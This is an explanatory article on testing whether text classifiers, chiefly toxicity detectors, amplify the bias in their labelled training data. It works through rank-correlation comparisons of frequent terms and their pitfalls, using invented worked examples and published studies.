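# Testing whether text classifiers amplify the bias of their training data by comparing frequent terms

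## Bias in labelled text and what it means to amplify it

A text classifier is a model that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes. Websites use classifiers to find abusive comments, and testing companies use them to score short written answers. Most classifiers learn from texts that people have already sorted, so they can pick up bias from the texts or from the people who sorted them. A classifier may reproduce that bias, reduce it or amplify it. One simple test for amplification compares the words that are frequent in the texts people put in a class with the words that are frequent in the texts the model puts there. What the test can establish depends on how classifiers acquire bias.

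### Training and testing a classifier

The most studied case is the detection of toxic comments, which are so rude or unreasonable that they are likely to drive people out of a discussion. Developers begin with labelled data, which are texts that people have sorted into the classes the model is to learn. For Civil Comments, a widely used collection, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues had crowd workers rate 1.8 million comments from online forums as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic" (*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, 2019).

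During training, the model gives each comment a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the scores come closer, on average, to the labels. A decision rule then turns each score into a class, which is the model's prediction. The rule is usually a threshold, and every comment that scores above it is classed as toxic. Because a model may have memorised its training texts, developers test it on held-out texts, which have labels but were not used in training.

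Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, give a convenient worked case. They trained a language model on 20,000 labelled comments from Civil Comments, used another 4,000 to check it after training, and kept a further 4,000 for the final test, with these results:

| | Predicted not toxic | Predicted toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled not toxic | 3,566 | 118 |
| Labelled toxic | 120 | 196 |

The false positive rate is the share of comments labelled harmless that the model flags as toxic, here 118 out of 3,684, or 3.2%. The true positive rate is the share of comments labelled toxic that the model flags, here 196 out of 316, or 62%. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that match the labels, is 94%. This is only slightly better than the 92% a model would score by never flagging anything, since so few of the comments are toxic.

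Both kinds of error harm people. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, call the removal of legitimate comments over-moderation and the failure to remove harmful ones under-moderation. The first keeps people out of public discussion, and the second leaves them exposed to abuse. False positives are judged against the labels, so if the raters got a comment wrong, a model that repeats their mistake is scored as correct.

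The errors in the table nearly cancel, since people labelled 316 comments toxic and the model labelled 314. Dhara and Sheth take this balance as a sign that the model leans neither towards over-flagging nor towards missing abuse, which is right for the test set as a whole. But the 118 false positives could still be concentrated in comments that contain particular words, and the 120 misses in other comments. Dhara and Sheth found that the false positives tended to be political or emotional comments with no harassment in them.

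### Two senses of "bias"

In its most neutral use, "bias" means a systematic deviation from some standard, and Fazelpour and Danks (2021) insist in *Algorithmic bias* that one has to say which standard. Predictions can meet a statistical standard and violate a moral one, or the reverse. We need to distinguish two senses here.

One is a statistical association between a term and a label. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2024) counts a word as biased in the training data if the labels of the texts containing it are distributed very differently from the labels in the data overall. For a single class, the relevant quantity is the class rate of the term:

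class rate = (texts in the class that contain the term) ÷ (all texts that contain the term)

This definition does not imply that anyone has done wrong. The word "idiot" will have a high class rate in any collection of toxic comments, and a classifier that did not use this information would perform poorly.

The other sense of bias is an unfair disadvantage to a group of people. Word counts alone cannot establish this, because it depends on what happens to those people. The risk arises mostly with identity terms, which are words such as "gay", "Muslim" or "women" that name a social group. In Civil Comments, Borkan and colleagues found that raters had judged 8% of all comments toxic, but 28% of those that mentioned homosexual people. Raters also marked which identities each comment mentioned, so these figures don't come from a word search. The rate for comments mentioning heterosexual people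 was 23%, so a high rate need not reflect hostility towards the group mentioned, and perhaps arguments about sexuality tend to become toxic.

If a model learns this statistical association and gives a high score to any comment containing "gay", it can put gay people at an unfair disadvantage. A website that uses the model to delete high-scoring comments will delete harmless remarks by gay people about their own lives and make it harder for anyone to discuss the subject.

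### The case of "gay" on Wikipedia

This happened to researchers at Jigsaw, a Google unit that built tools for moderating online discussion. Their paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), describes a classifier they trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss their articles. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man".

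Dixon and colleagues traced the problem to the training data. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the comments labelled toxic but in only 0.5% of comments overall. In a held-out sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. Together, these figures imply that about 58% of comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005), six times the rate for all comments. The estimate is rough because the inputs are rounded. It suggests that the model saw about 640 comments containing the word, fewer than 300 of them harmless, and the team thought these were too few examples to teach it the difference between a slur and a self-description. "Queer" and "homosexual" were four or five times as common in toxic comments as overall, but "feminist" was equally common in both and "atheist" was slightly rarer in toxic comments.

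To measure the effect on the model, they wrote sentence templates, some harmless ("I am a ___ person, ask me anything") and some toxic ("I hate all ___"), and filled the blanks with a wide range of identity terms. This produced 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. The model's false positive rate varied widely from term to term. It would have been the same for every term if the model's predictions had not depended on which group a sentence named.

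To correct this, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, presumed harmless, that contained the worst-affected terms, until the balance of toxic and harmless texts for each term matched that of the whole collection. They also matched by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. The summed differences between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate fell by 29%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages did not help, which is good evidence that the improvement came from the balance rather than the amount of text. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed.

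Dixon and colleagues called what they measured "unintended bias" and reserved the word "unfair" for its effects, because the same model can have different effects in different uses. If a site deletes the comments with the highest scores, people who write about being gay are disadvantaged. If moderators read the highest-scoring comments first and publish whatever passes, the same people may see their comments appear sooner, while everyone else waits longer. If the site publishes approved comments in one batch, the order of review may make no difference to anyone.

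Later work has found the problem reduced, though not gone. Borkan and colleagues compared two versions of Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity service. In the early version, a harmless test sentence containing "homosexual" had a 43% chance of scoring lower for toxicity than a toxic sentence about some other group. In the version built with the remedy just described, the chance was 91%. In 2025, Hartmann and colleagues still found that five commercial moderation services frequently relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech.

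The pattern of errors seems different in large language models. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four models sentences identical except for the group named. Most of the apparent differences in false positives between groups disappeared once the sentences matched, but differences in missed abuse remained. Two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o on harmless comments and found that roughly half of those it wrongly flagged contained no offensive terms.

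### Reproducing, weakening and amplifying

The Wikipedia experiment shows that the model relied on identity terms, but not whether it associated them with toxicity more strongly than its training labels did. In the template sentences, the same share of sentences was toxic for every term, so the test labels contained no association between terms and toxicity for the predictions to exceed. On real comments, a model that flagged 58% of those containing "gay" would only match its training data, and it might still flag "I am a gay man".

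To settle the matter one has to compare labels and predictions on the same held-out texts. Say that 100 of these contain "gay" and that people labelled 28 of them toxic, against 8% of the remaining comments. The gap is 20 percentage points. Suppose also that the model flags 8% of the remaining comments. Then there are three possibilities:

- It flags 28 of the 100, the gap stays at 20 points, and the model reproduces the association.
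- It flags 18, the gap shrinks to 10 points, and the model weakens the association.
- It flags 38, the gap grows to 30 points, and the model amplifies the association.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, define amplification in just this way for classifiers that score school tests: the gap between groups in the predictions minus the gap in the labels. A positive result means amplification, a result near zero means reproduction, and a negative one means that the model has weakened the association or even reversed it. The reason for comparing gaps, and not just the rates for one term, is that a model may flag more of everything. If a lower threshold raised both rates by 10 points, to 38% and 18%, the gap would still be 20. (Other formal measures, some of them based on ratios, need not agree with this one.)

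A model can reproduce an association while misclassifying individual comments. The model that flags 28 of the 100 may have wrongly flagged 10 of the 72 harmless comments, about one in seven, and missed 10 toxic ones. These errors cancel in the total. Within any group of texts, the predicted rate minus the labelled rate equals the share of texts wrongly flagged minus the share wrongly missed. Amplification therefore appears only when the two kinds of error are unbalanced and the imbalance differs between groups.

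Amplification can be small in practice. Human markers of science answers by eighth-graders in California gave the top score less often to pupils still learning English than to other pupils. The classifiers that the *BRIDGE* team trained on small samples of those answers widened the gap on all five questions, but only by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, or 3% to 9% of the gap already in the marks. The team trained each classifier ten times to make sure the effect was not an accident of one run.

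### Where to look first

The difference between copying a bias and adding to it matters to whoever has to fix the model. Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, list several places where bias can enter, including the labels, the selection of texts and the fitting of the model. They complain that much research treats the symptoms without asking which source is responsible.

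If the model has only reproduced an association, the cause is probably in the data or the labels. The raters may share a prejudice or misread the way some groups write. The sample may contain too many hostile comments about one group, or the site's users may really be hostile. A more accurate model would not fix any of this, because it would copy the same labels more closely. If the association is stronger in the predictions than in the labels, the labels cannot explain the excess, and it makes sense to examine the training and the decision rule. Shah and colleagues point out that a model can exaggerate a small, acceptable difference even when the labels and the sample are sound.

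This advice suggests where to start but does not establish the cause of the bias. A model can inherit some of its bias and add more, and the best remedy may not directly address the cause. Dixon and colleagues blamed a mixture of unbalanced data and overfitting, in which a model treats accidental patterns in its training texts as general rules, and they addressed both by adding texts. A model that does not amplify bias may still be unfair. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) warns that amplification measures only whether a model matches its training data, which may already be biased.

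Researchers have tried various shortcuts for telling the cases apart. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) checks whether a difference between patient groups in a medical language model's output has the same sign as the difference in word frequencies in its training text, and labels the finding "Reflection" if it does. By that rule, a model that doubled the difference would still count as reflecting it. *How far can bias go?* (2024), a study of gender and occupations in generated text, computes the average change from data to output. It also computes a correlation between the two and treats a high correlation as a sign that the output mirrors the data.

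The frequent-term comparison also relies on a correlation, but it needs even less information, only the order of the most frequent terms in the texts that people labelled toxic and their order in the texts that the model predicts to be toxic. It is meant to test whether the model's associations are stronger than those in its labelled data.

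## How the frequent-term comparison is carried out

For each class, the tester lists the terms in the texts labeled as that class and the terms in the texts the model predicts to be in it. Each list is ranked by how many of those texts contain the term. The tester then calculates a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how well the two rankings agree, and takes a high value as a sign that the model has not amplified the bias in its labels.

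Searches of the research literature have found no paper that carries out this test in full, though one may exist. The test has no known author or standard procedure, so anyone who runs it has to make a series of small decisions. Some of these can change the result as much as replacing a trained classifier with a random one.

### An example with six terms

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people have labelled a set of held-out comments, and a trained classifier has predicted a class for each. For comparison, a second rule ignores the text and flags 10% of the comments at random. The last column shows the expected number of comments flagged by this second rule.

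| Term | Comments containing it | Labelled toxic | Flagged by trained classifier | Flagged by random rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 3,000 | 300 | 294 | 300 |
| idiot | 250 | 200 | 190 | 25 |
| women | 1,000 | 120 | 122 | 100 |
| black | 500 | 80 | 106 | 50 |
| muslim | 300 | 60 | 77 | 30 |
| gay | 150 | 40 | 54 | 15 |

A comment can contain several of these terms, so the column totals are not comment counts. The trained classifier gives the same term order as the labels, with "people" first and "gay" last. Under the random rule, "idiot" falls from second place to fifth because the rule flags each term in proportion to how common it is. Results from a single run would vary around these numbers, and "idiot" and "muslim", at 25 and 30, could easily change places. Spearman's rho, the usual rank correlation, is 1 for the trained classifier and 0.66 for the random rule.

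### Choosing the class

If there are only two classes, the test should use the rarer one. The non-toxic comments in the example show why. By label, 2,700 of them contain "people", 880 "women", 420 "black", 240 "muslim", 110 "gay" and 50 "idiot". For the same words, the random rule leaves 2,700, 900, 450, 270, 135 and 225 comments unflagged. Only "gay" and "idiot" swap ranks, so the correlation is 0.94, even though the rule ignores what the comments say. The correlation is high because most of the collection is non-toxic, so both lists mainly reflect how common each word is overall.

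A classifier with more classes, such as one that separates racist, sexist and other abuse, needs a separate comparison for each.

### Choosing the texts

The tester can run the model on its training texts, on held-out texts or on a new collection without labels. Held-out texts are the best choice, because any difference between the frequent-term lists then comes from the model's errors on new text.

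Running the comparison on training texts can make a model look better than it is. A model that had memorised all its training labels would reproduce the labelled list perfectly and score 1, however it classified new comments.

There are often too few held-out texts. Dhara and Sheth's final test had only 316 comments labelled toxic. A term that occurs in 2% of those appears in about six comments, so one or two errors could move it several places in the ranking.

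A new collection can be as large as the tester likes, but without labels it provides only the predicted list. The labelled list must come from elsewhere, usually the training data, and the two lists may then differ because people were discussing different things. If only the labelled comments date from an election year, the candidates' names will rank high in the labelled list and low in the predicted one, even if the model makes no mistakes.

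*Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), a study of gender bias in image recognition, compares associations in labelled training images with associations in the predictions for a separate, unlabelled set. This comparison is sound only if the two sets are similar in composition, which a random split makes likely. In *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification* (2020), the words that mattered most to a classifier had similar distributions in the training, development and test parts of a randomly split collection. *Directional Bias Amplification* relies less on this similarity because it uses the training set only to find the direction of each association and measures everything else on the test set.

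### Splitting the texts into terms

A program called a tokenizer splits each text into words. Whoever sets it up has to decide whether to count "Muslim" and "muslim" as the same term, whether to count "Muslims" separately, and how to handle apostrophes.

Small choices in tokenization can badly distort the results. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) tested several automatic measures of bias on replies in which language models refused a request. One measure looks for words from HurtLex, a lexicon of hurtful words. Its tokenizer split "can't" into "can" and "t", and HurtLex includes "can", so the refusal phrase itself made every refusal match. A frequent-term comparison should use the same tokenizer for both classes, so such an error would not favour either list. But a fragment such as "t" would rank high in both and make them look more alike.

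Testers can also count phrases. "Gay marriage" is more informative than "gay", but a phrase is rarer than the words in it, so the counts are smaller and more of them tie. *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations* (Badjatiya, Gupta and Varma, 2019) counts only single words because longer phrases would have needed considerable computing power.

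The tester next removes stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of" that carry little meaning on their own. If the tester leaves them in, they fill the top of both lists in much the same order. If four stop words headed both lists in the example, in the same order and above the six terms, the random rule's correlation would rise from 0.66 to 0.93, even though its treatment of the six terms would be unchanged.

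Most standard stop-word lists include pronouns, so a tester interested in gender may want to keep "she" and "her". A tester can also filter out stop words by comparing how many texts in each class contain each word. Badjatiya and colleagues, who were looking for words that a hate speech classifier had stereotyped, kept only words that occurred in more hateful texts than neutral ones. This works for their purpose but is too strict for a frequent-term comparison, because it would remove all six terms in the example except "idiot".

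### Counting texts or occurrences

A term's frequency can mean the number of texts that contain it or the number of times it occurs. Counting texts is safer, because a text that repeats a word many times then counts only once. In the example, 40 toxic comments contain "gay". If one of them contained it 100 times and the others once each, the term would have 139 occurrences. It would then move from sixth place to third, ahead of "women", if the other terms occurred once per comment. It would rise the same way in the predicted list only if the model flagged that comment.

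Related work differs on whether to count every occurrence of a word or the number of texts that contain it. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* counts every occurrence in the notes on each group of patients and converts the total to a rate per 10,000 words, since hospitals write more about some groups than others. This conversion does not change how words rank within a list, because it divides every count in the list by the same number. Badjatiya and colleagues use both kinds of count. They keep only words that occur a minimum number of times, then rank those words by the number of texts that contain them.

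### How many terms to compare

The tester keeps only the k most frequent terms in each list. When k is small, a single term can change the score a lot. The random rule in the example scores 0.40 if k is five and 0.66 if k is six, because the sixth term, "gay", comes last in both lists and so only increases their agreement.

A large k brings in rarer terms, whose counts may be so close together that a few errors determine their order. Word frequency tends to drop steeply after the most common terms. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025) found this pattern in collections of prompts for testing the safety of image generators, where the ten most frequent words made up 11% of all words and "woman" alone made up 3%.

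The tester can set a minimum count instead of fixing k. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) compares gender bias in the captions of a huge image collection with gender bias in a model. It uses only words that appear in the captions at least 100 times.

In either case, it is worth repeating the analysis with other cut-offs. *VIBE* (2026), which measures bias in models that respond to recorded speech, discards any answer that appears fewer than ten times in the data. It also repeats the analysis with minimums of 1, 2, 5, 20 and 40, using Spearman's rho to check whether the models stay in the same order. The order stayed the same within the usable range. With no minimum, the analysis included rare answers, which tend to come from only one or a few groups of speakers and so made the groups look more different than they were.

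### Terms that appear in only one list

The two lists may contain different terms. If k is four, the labelled list in the example is "people", "idiot", "women", "black", and the random rule's list is "people", "women", "black", "muslim". A rank correlation requires two ranks for every term, so the tester has to decide how to handle "idiot" and "muslim", which each appear in only one list.

Dropping the terms on which the two lists disagree most is the easiest solution, but a bad way to test for amplification. The three remaining terms are in the same order in both lists, so the random rule scores 1, as high as the trained classifier.

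It is also unnecessary, because the tester still has the count for "idiot" even though the term did not make the random rule's top four. Ranking all five terms that appear in either list by their full counts gives a correlation of 0.40. Someone who has only the published lists can rank the missing terms as tied just below last place, which here also gives 0.40. A third option is to take the terms from the labelled list alone, but this would miss any term that appears only in the model's top list.

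Dropping a term makes sense when there is no second count to compare. *Correlation-Based Method for Sentiment Classification* (2016) started with 1,315 Twitter terms that people had ranked by how positive they were, and compared this ranking with scores calculated from its own training data. Only 552 of the terms occurred in that data, so it left out the rest. The best of several scoring methods reached a Kendall's tau of 0.64, and the next best reached 0.44.

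### Spearman's rho

Spearman's rho is the ordinary linear correlation, calculated on the ranks of the terms instead of their counts. If r and s are a term's ranks in the two lists, and r̄ and s̄ are the average ranks, then

rho = Σ(r − r̄)(s − s̄) ÷ √(Σ(r − r̄)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

where Σ means the sum over all terms. If no terms tie, there is a shorter formula that gives the same answer. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026), a paper on explaining what language models represent internally, sets out both:

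rho = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a term's two ranks and n is the number of terms. For the trained classifier every d is zero, so rho is 1. The random rule gives these differences:

| Term | Rank by label | Rank by random rule | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| idiot | 2 | 5 | −3 | 9 |
| women | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| black | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| muslim | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
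| gay | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The squares add up to 12, so rho = 1 − (6 × 12) ÷ (6 × 35) = 1 − 72 ÷ 210 = 0.66. Because the formula squares the differences, one large change in rank counts for more than several small ones, and "idiot" alone accounts for 9 of the 12.

### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau looks at pairs of terms. A pair is concordant if both lists put its terms in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and n terms,

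tau = (C − D) ÷ (n(n − 1) ÷ 2)

The denominator is the total number of pairs, which is 15 for six terms. The trained classifier ranks all 15 pairs in the same order as the labels, so tau is 1. The random rule ranks "idiot" below "women", "black" and "muslim", while the labels rank it above them. These are the only three discordant pairs, so tau = (12 − 3) ÷ 15 = 0.60.

Tau is easier to explain than rho. A tau of 0.60 means the two lists put 80% of term pairs in the same order and 20% in the opposite order. The two coefficients are on different scales, so a tau from one study should not be compared with a rho from another.

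Either Spearman's rho or tau will do for comparing frequent terms. In *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth*, Aka, Burke and colleagues (2021) prefer a version of tau for their work on image labels because, they say, Spearman's coefficient assumes linearity. However, that linear relationship is between ranks, so rho is 1 whenever both lists have the same order, even if the counts are not linearly related.

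### Ties

Two terms that occur in the same number of texts have no natural order. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, explain that statisticians usually treat a tie as missing information, assuming that one item really belongs above the other but that the data are not enough to tell which.

The standard way to compute rho gives tied terms the average of the places they occupy. If the trained classifier had flagged 77 comments with "black" and 77 with "muslim", the two terms would share fourth and fifth place, and each would get rank 4.5. The shorter formula for rho is not exact when there are ties, though in this case it and the full formula both give 0.99.

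Kendall's tau has two versions for ties. Tau-a keeps the formula above and counts a tied pair as neither concordant nor discordant. The result is the average of the taus that one would get by breaking the ties in every possible way. Tau-b also removes tied pairs from the bottom of the fraction:

tau-b = (C − D) ÷ √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

N is the number of pairs, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied in the first and second lists. With "black" and "muslim" tied in the predictions, 14 pairs are concordant and none are discordant, so tau-a is 14 ÷ 15 = 0.93 and tau-b is 14 ÷ √(15 × 14) = 0.97.

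According to Corsi and Urbano, tau-a suits cases where one ranking is the reference and the aim is to see how accurately the other reproduces it, while tau-b measures agreement when neither ranking is the reference. Either could be justified here. The labels are a reference in the sense that the model learned from them, but they are also the source of much of the bias.

The worst option is to let the software break ties by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. Terms that tie in both lists will then appear in the same order in each, which creates agreement that is not in the data. Corsi and Urbano found that this inflated agreement when they compared search engines' rankings, in which 26% of documents tied on average. Ties are likely to be common among rarer terms too, since many words occur in exactly three or four texts.

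### Rank-biased overlap

Rho and tau give every rank equal weight and require both lists to contain the same terms. Rank-biased overlap, which Webber and colleagues devised for comparing search results, gives more weight to the top of the lists and can compare lists that contain different terms.

To calculate it, one goes down both lists together. At each depth d, the agreement A is the number of terms that appear in the top d places of both lists, divided by d. The score is a weighted sum of these agreements:

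RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + A₂p + A₃p² + A₄p³ + …)

The tester chooses p, the persistence, between 0 and 1. A low p puts nearly all the weight on the first few places, and a high p spreads it further down. The score is 0 if the lists have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical.

The labelled list and the random rule's list both begin with "people", so A₁ is 1. The lists share one of their top two terms, two of their top three and three of their top four. From the fifth place on, the agreement is complete. If p is 0.5, the weights are a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, and the score is 0.82.

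The formula assumes infinitely long lists, so testers with real lists have to account for the missing terms. They usually report an estimate that assumes the last known agreement continues through the rest of the lists. With only the top four terms of each list, the tester gets an estimate of 0.80 without having to drop "idiot" or look up its count. The missing terms could only move the value between 0.79 and 0.82.

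A high p makes this problem worse. At 0.9, more than half the weight falls below the sixth place, so a score computed from six-term lists depends mostly on terms outside the lists. A low p is a disadvantage when studying bias, because identity terms are seldom the most frequent words in a class, and at 0.5 a disagreement that begins at the sixth place can lower the score by at most 0.03.

Rank-biased overlap has no negative values, and two lists of the same six terms in opposite orders would still score 0.09 at a p of 0.5. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) used it in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* to compare how people and language models ranked the quality of different models' answers. They interpreted the average score of 0.44 as low agreement.

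### Interpreting the coefficient

Researchers have not agreed how high the Spearman coefficient must be before a tester can conclude that a model has not amplified bias. *Contexts Matter* (2024), a study of fairness testing, follows a convention from software engineering that calls a coefficient above 0.39 moderate, above 0.69 strong and above 0.89 very strong. By that convention, the trained classifier's result is very strong and the random rule's is moderate. But the random rule's result also becomes very strong if the tester forgets to remove the stop words or picks the wrong class.

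A better baseline is the score of the random rule itself, which the tester can compute on the same texts, with the same stop words, k and treatment of missing terms, and report beside the model's score. Koo and colleagues similarly tested for biases such as a preference for whichever answer comes first, and counted a model as biased only if it exceeded the rate that random choices would produce. A model that beats the random rule has learned something from its labels, but it may still amplify bias. The trained classifier scores 1 although it flags 54 comments containing "gay" and people labelled only 40 of them toxic.

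It also helps to read the lists. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) recounts a finding by Wiegand and colleagues that the words most closely tied to hateful texts included "football" and "commentator", neither of which is offensive. *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations* lists the twenty words that mattered most for each predicted class, and those for business news included "boston" and "massachusetts" because many of the business articles came from *The Boston Globe*. If a model learns a quirk like this from its labelled data, the odd words may rank high in both lists and raise the correlation, but a person reading the lists would notice them.

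### Related checks in published work

Several published methods use parts of this procedure. The simplest use only the labelled data. *Independent Ethical Assessment of Text Classification Models* (2021) counted identity terms in the training comments for a hate speech classifier and found that "gay" and "white" were disproportionately common in the hateful ones. It treated this as a warning of possible false positives.

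Badjatiya and colleagues came closer, with one list of suspect words from the labels and another from the model. They used about 96,000 Wikipedia comments and 24,000 tweets. The first list contains frequent words that occur in more hateful texts than neutral ones. In one case, 13 of the 17 tweets that mentioned one account were labelled hateful, and the classifier gave a harmless tweet that mentioned it a hate score of 0.80. For the second list, they gave the classifier single words and ranked them by score. In their example, a classifier assigns the word "muslims" on its own a 0.81 probability of being hateful.

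They used the two lists to pick out words to replace with something more general, such as the word's part of speech, before training the classifier again. They did not correlate the lists. Their single-word scores also measure something other than term frequency. "People" heads every list in the six-term example because it is so common, but a classifier might well give the word a low score on its own.

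Aka and colleagues did not use human labels. Their image classifier had thousands of possible labels, and they argued that human annotation on that scale is often incomplete and may itself be biased. They ranked labels such as "bike" by how much more strongly the predictions associated them with "woman" than with "man". The order depended heavily on the measure of association, and two of the measures shared only 7 of their top 100 labels. This was partly because some measures favour common labels and others rare ones, so the team chose normalized pointwise mutual information, which adjusts for frequency, unlike a ranking by raw counts.

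Other researchers have correlated bias in the data with bias in the model without ranking frequent terms. *How far can bias go?* calculates Pearson's coefficient from the percentages of women in different occupations. A model could exaggerate every difference by the same factor and still have a Pearson coefficient of 1, so the study also needs its separate measure of amplification.

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* examined 59 words for crime and 42 for personality traits. For each word, it measured the difference in frequency between captions about women and captions about men, then compared that difference with the gender bias of CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Every crime word except "felony" leaned towards men in both the captions and the model, as did most of the traits. The two biases were therefore mostly in the same direction, but the correlation between them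 was low, though positive.

Other checks keep the size of each difference. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) studied models that wrongly refuse to rewrite hateful text in inoffensive language. For each category of target, such as a religion, it divides the category's share of the false refusals by its share of the dataset. A result above 1 means that the category is over-represented among the refusals. Wang and colleagues, who studied language models as moderators, calculated a similar index for the topics of wrongly flagged comments. Media, debate and entertainment had the highest values, while healthcare showed almost no excess. The pattern was much the same for short comments as for comments of any length.

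*Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2024) uses the most direct check, which takes the texts containing a single word and subtracts the percentage that belong to a class from the percentage the model assigns to it. For example, if 65% of the texts containing "outside" belong to a class and the model assigns 70% of them to that class, the bias is 5 percentage points.

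## What a high or low correlation shows

Rank correlation works well for checking whether two collections contain the same kind of text, but it is a poor test of whether a model has strengthened the link between a word and a class. That link can grow much stronger before any term changes rank, and the coefficient can fall even when the link has not changed.

### Telling kinds of text apart

In 1989 Stig Johansson and Knut Hofland took the 89 most common words in a collection of British English, ranked them separately in each genre, and used Spearman's rho to see which genres were most alike. They had no independent record of how similar the genres were, so it was hard to judge how reliable the results were. The linguist Adam Kilgarriff avoided this problem in *Using Word Frequency Lists to Measure Corpus Homogeneity and Similarity between Corpora* by mixing two kinds of text in known proportions.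 One collection might be 80% newspaper articles and 20% articles from the *British Medical Journal*, the next 70% and 30%, and the next 60% and 40%. A good measure should rate the first collection as more similar to the second than to the third. Each set of mixtures gave 105 such comparisons, and random guessing would get about half of them right.

Kilgarriff tried rho against a measure based on chi-square, which uses the sizes of the counts as well as their order. For each word it takes the actual count in a collection, o, and the count one would expect if both collections came from the same source, e, and adds up (o − e)² ÷ e. Averaged over three sets of mixtures, the two measures got these shares of the comparisons right:

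| Most common words used | Spearman's rho | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 79% |
| 40 | 82% | 87% |
| 160 | 85% | 91% |
| 640 | 87% | 94% |
| 5,120 | 88% | 93% |

With ten words, rho did no better than guessing. The ten most common English words, which include "the" and "of", probably come in much the same order in most kinds of writing. How often they occur is more informative than their order. For the medical journal, chi-square got 99% of the comparisons right using only the word "the".

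In a larger test, Kilgarriff (2001), in *Comparing Corpora*, built 21 sets of mixtures from seven newspapers and periodicals and compared the 500 most common words. Chi-square was more accurate on 13 sets and rho on five, and they tied on three. The margins seem to have been small. On the four sets for which Kilgarriff gives percentages, both measures scored between 91% and 100% and differed by at most three points, with rho ahead on three. Both also beat three measures built on statistical language models, which scored between 80% and 89% and took about twelve hours to run instead of a minute.

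These results were all for English. In *Corpus Similarity Measures Remain Robust Across Diverse Languages*, Li and Dunn (2022) repeated the exercise in 39 languages with the simpler question of whether rho could be used to tell if two samples came from the same source. They took 25,000-word samples from tweets, web pages and Wikipedia, and made 600 pairs for each language, half from the same source and half from different ones. They ranked the 5,000 most frequent items, which were words in some languages and short strings of characters in others. They used training data to set a cut-off for rho, and predicted "same source" for every pair above it.

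On data that Li and Dunn had kept back until the end, rho was right for every pair in 31 of the languages, and its lowest accuracy was 97.4%, for Tagalog and Thai. Its accuracy was still at least 96% in every language when they chose the items from unrelated texts, a mixture of Bible translations, news commentary and film subtitles. Chi-square was about as accurate, but they preferred rho, partly because chi-square depends on sample size and has no upper limit.

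However, each language needed its own cut-off. A rho of 0.6 would be very high for two samples of Estonian and very low for two samples of Swedish. This is a good reason to distrust any general rule that a coefficient above some value is "strong", since the right threshold depends on the language and on what one counts.

So rho can distinguish a newspaper from a medical journal, or tweets from an encyclopedia, because thousands of words differ in frequency between them and the coefficient adds up many small shifts. A toxicity classifier that has come to associate the word "gay" too strongly with toxicity may change the position of only one term among fifty. The two lists in a frequent-term comparison also come largely from the same texts. Kilgarriff made sure that no passage appeared in more than one collection in a set, but more than 60% of the comments that Dhara and Sheth's classifier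 flagged were also in the labelled toxic class. Two lists with that much text in common will agree fairly well however the model classifies the rest.

### What the ranks leave out

A model can put a text in the class either correctly or wrongly, so the number of flagged texts that contain a term is a sum of two parts:

predicted count = (true positive rate × texts labelled in the class) + (false positive rate × texts labelled outside it)

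Both rates are for texts containing that term. The formula is true by definition, so it holds however the model works. A tester who compares frequent terms sees only the order of the sums and loses the other information in the formula.

The trained classifier in the invented six-term example has a true positive rate of 0.8 for every term, so it catches four in five toxic comments whichever word they contain. Its false positive rate varies:

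| Term | False positive rate | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | All flagged | Class rate by label | Class rate by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 0.02 | 240 | 54 | 294 | 10% | 10% |
| idiot | 0.60 | 160 | 30 | 190 | 80% | 76% |
| women | 0.03 | 96 | 26 | 122 | 12% | 12% |
| black | 0.10 | 64 | 42 | 106 | 16% | 21% |
| muslim | 0.12 | 48 | 29 | 77 | 20% | 26% |
| gay | 0.20 | 32 | 22 | 54 | 27% | 36% |

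People labelled 27% of the comments containing "gay" as toxic, and the model flags 36% of them. The rate rises from 20% to 26% for "muslim" and from 16% to 21% for "black". The rate for "people" hardly changes, so the model isn't flagging more of everything. The gap between "gay" and "people" grows from 17 percentage points to 26. The model's rho is 1 even though, by any ordinary standard, it amplifies the association between these groups and toxicity.

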